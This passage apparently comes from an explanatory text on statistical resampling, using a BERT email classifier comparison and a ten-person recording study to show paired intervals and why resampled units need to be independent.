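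Bista and colleagues used this method to compare BERT's false alarms per 10,000 emails at a 2% base rate. The ordinary threshold raised 83 (95% interval 55 to 113), and *ConformalGuard* raised 58 (35 to 83). The paired interval for the reduction of 25 was 10 to 43, so the reduction is very probably not due to chance, even though the two separate intervals overlap.

Resampling works only if the units it draws are independent. A bank should resample whole cards rather than single payments, because payments from one stolen card tend to resemble each other. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 700 recordings from 10 people. The classifier classified 7 of the 10 people correctly, and the 95% interval for its accuracy was 35% to 93%, however many recordings each person supplied.
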